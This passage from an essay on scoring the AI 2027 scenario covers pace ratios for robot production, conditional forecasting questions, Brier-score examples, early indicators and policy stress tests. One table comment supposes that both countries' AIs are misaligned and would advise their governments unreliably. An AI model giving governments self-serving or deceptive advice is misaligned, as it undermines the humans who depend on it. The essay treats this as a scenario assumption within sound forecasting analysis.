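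Someone who applied the software grade to the whole story would expect a million robots a month about three and a half years too early. The overall ratio also changes over time, even though software and factories each keep a constant speed. In the fourth column, it falls from 65% when superintelligence arrives to 41% when the factories reach a million robots a month, and to 31% at the end.

### Why the dynamics can't be the only score

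A grader who ignored timing could never prove a scenario wrong. If nobody had built a special economic zone by 2040, a defender could still say the zones were coming later than expected. Lifland told AXRP that a claim is more likely to be true if its author stays vague and avoids taking a stance, and removing the dates from a detailed scenario makes it vague in the same way.

The authors ask whether events are veering off in another direction before they calculate a pace, which is a partial safeguard. But they don't specify how late an event must be to count as a miss. They could fix this by setting a limit in advance, such as treating the claim about AI management as false rather than slow if factories took more than ten times as long as in the story.

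Such a limit would also reflect how the plot depends on timing. A tenfold delay in construction could give China the industrial lead and let rival AI developers catch up, so some of the scenario's dynamics would no longer occur. A very low pace ratio is therefore evidence against the causal story as well as the dates.

### Turning the robot claim into questions

The chance of reaching a million robots a month by the end of 2028 combines the chance that superintelligence arrives in time with the chance that the robots follow if it does. One forecaster might put these at 10% and 80%, and another at 80% and 10%. Both would forecast 8%, despite disagreeing about both probabilities. METR's report should raise each forecaster's estimate for superintelligence, but not their estimate for the robots if it arrives.

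A conditional question separates the two judgements: if superintelligence arrives, what is the probability that the world will make a million general-purpose robots a month within 12, 36 or 120 months? Twelve months is roughly the race ending's schedule, 36 is three times slower and 120 is ten times slower. Forecasters would have to agree on several definitions first:

- Superintelligence arrives on the date when a named panel of evaluators decides that one system far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.
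- A general-purpose robot can switch between many kinds of factory work without new hardware, which excludes vacuum cleaners, vehicles and fixed machine tools.
- Output is the average over three months and counts only robots that work on delivery.
- If superintelligence hasn't arrived by an agreed year, nobody receives a score.

The second definition is narrower than AI 2027's, which includes vehicles and machine tools, so a fair test of AI 2027 would need another version that uses its broader definition. The panel's date for the arrival of superintelligence also matters a great deal for the shortest question. A six-month disagreement among the evaluators could easily change the answer for 12 months but would rarely change it for 120.

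Forecasters can then use the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities. For N questions it is

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose Ann and Ben both accept AI 2027's dynamics and expect superintelligence to lead to a robot boom. Ann gives 70%, 90% and 95% for the three deadlines, while Ben gives 10%, 50% and 90%. Their scores depend on when output reaches a million a month:

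| When output reaches a million a month | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 months | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| After 30 months | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| After 60 months | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Not within 120 months | 0.73 | 0.36 |

If output got there after 30 months, for example, Ann's score would be (0.7² + 0.1² + 0.05²)/3, or 0.17. With only the ten-year question, Ann would get 0.0025 and Ben 0.01, so it would be nearly impossible to see the disagreement that shows up at the shorter deadlines. Both do badly in the last row because the robot boom they expected never came.

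One buildout wouldn't prove who was the better forecaster. Even if Ann's probabilities were exactly right, the buildout would have a 30% chance of missing the 12-month deadline, and Ben would then score better. The three questions are also about the same event, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated ones. Comparing the forecasters would require a longer record on smaller questions that resolve sooner.

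*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) already provides some forecasts to score. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. With Kokotajlo's figure set at 55%, his Brier score would be 0.20 and Erdil's 0.64 if this happens, and 0.30 and 0.04 if it doesn't. Erdil also predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

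When Epoch AI published its study of robot production in April 2026, it also released a series of forecasting questions about robotics with the site Metaculus. Forecasts made before superintelligence arrives would be especially useful, because they would record how much growth people expected without it. A later grader could subtract that growth from the total and credit superintelligence with the rest.

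### Early signs

Some evidence about the factories should appear well before anyone makes a million robots a month. The table compares recent figures with what AI 2027 would require.

| Sign | Recent figure | What AI 2027 would require |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of the scarcest reducers | Enough for 500,000 humanoids a year | 24 times as much if the robots are all humanoids |
| Time from the last car to large-scale robot production | 17 to 20 months expected at Fremont | About five months in the slowdown ending |
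| Speed of construction compared with similar projects | About 2.5 times as fast at Musk's second Memphis data centre, with human managers | Five times wartime speed |
| Robots' share of labour in factories | About 3,000 humanoids sent to manufacturing in the first half of 2026 | Robots do much of the work, including building factories |

Reducer makers would have to order machines and open new lines before they could raise output, so their equipment orders are the earliest sign to watch. If superintelligence arrived when they had ordered only enough equipment to double production, reaching a million humanoids a month within a year would be very unlikely.

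A retooling timeline should give two dates, one for the first robot off the line and one for large-scale output, because the two are likely to be about a year apart at Fremont.

Robots' share of factory labour could rise for a long time before it had a dramatic effect. If robots do a share s of the work and the factory keeps the same number of people, output can grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

as long as materials and machines keep up. When robots do 10% of the work, output rises by only 11%. At 50% it doubles, and at 90% it grows tenfold. Going from 90% to 95% doubles it again, so the last few jobs matter far more than the first few. The share should include the factories that make gears and machine tools, since a fully automated assembly plant would still have to wait for parts from a supplier short of workers.

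Comparing AI-run projects with human-run ones would address the main dispute most directly. Before superintelligence exists, a manufacturer with several similar plants to refit could let AI plan some of the refits and people plan the rest, then compare how long they took. If current AI made the work three times as fast, we could discard lower estimates of how much superintelligence would speed it up. Someone who had thought speed-ups of 1.5, 3 and 5 equally likely would rule out 1.5, and their expected time for a tenfold rise in output at wartime rates would fall from nine months to six. If current AI made no difference, that would count against the scenario only a little, because a much more capable AI might still speed up the work.

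### Testing policies against a scenario

Governments have to choose policies before any of these scores are final. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) proposes working through each policy in a concrete scenario. Larsen points out that most plans for managing advanced AI are abstract enough to fit many futures, which makes their drawbacks hard to see. A plan that nobody has worked through in detail is also more likely to contain hidden contradictions. Larsen wants many competing scenarios, including both predictions and recommendations.

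To do this with AI 2027, a government could insert a policy into the story and ask at each step who would carry it out, what they would know and how long they would have. It could then repeat the exercise with slower factories. Here are three examples, with AI research on the scenario's schedule in both columns:

| Policy | Factories at AI 2027's pace | Factories ten times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Pause AI before it can automate its own research | Must start in 2027 | Must start in 2027 |
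| Limit robot production | Months to agree on limits, with each country's own AI advising its government | Years to agree, but still with each country's own AI advising its government |
| Install air filters and test for new viruses | About two and a half years before the attack | About 25 years before the attack |

The deadline for the pause doesn't depend on the factories. Slower factories make the limit on robots more practical, but both countries' AIs are misaligned, so officials would still need advice from another source. The extra time helps most with defences against disease, which could become part of ordinary building maintenance instead of a crash programme.

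Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or has no fallback if superintelligence takes longer. The same test applies to plans that depend on how fast factories are built. A government that counted on slow construction to keep AI dependent on people would be in trouble if converting factories took five months, and one that spent everything on a crisis in 2028 might have little left for a buildout that lasted until the 2040s.
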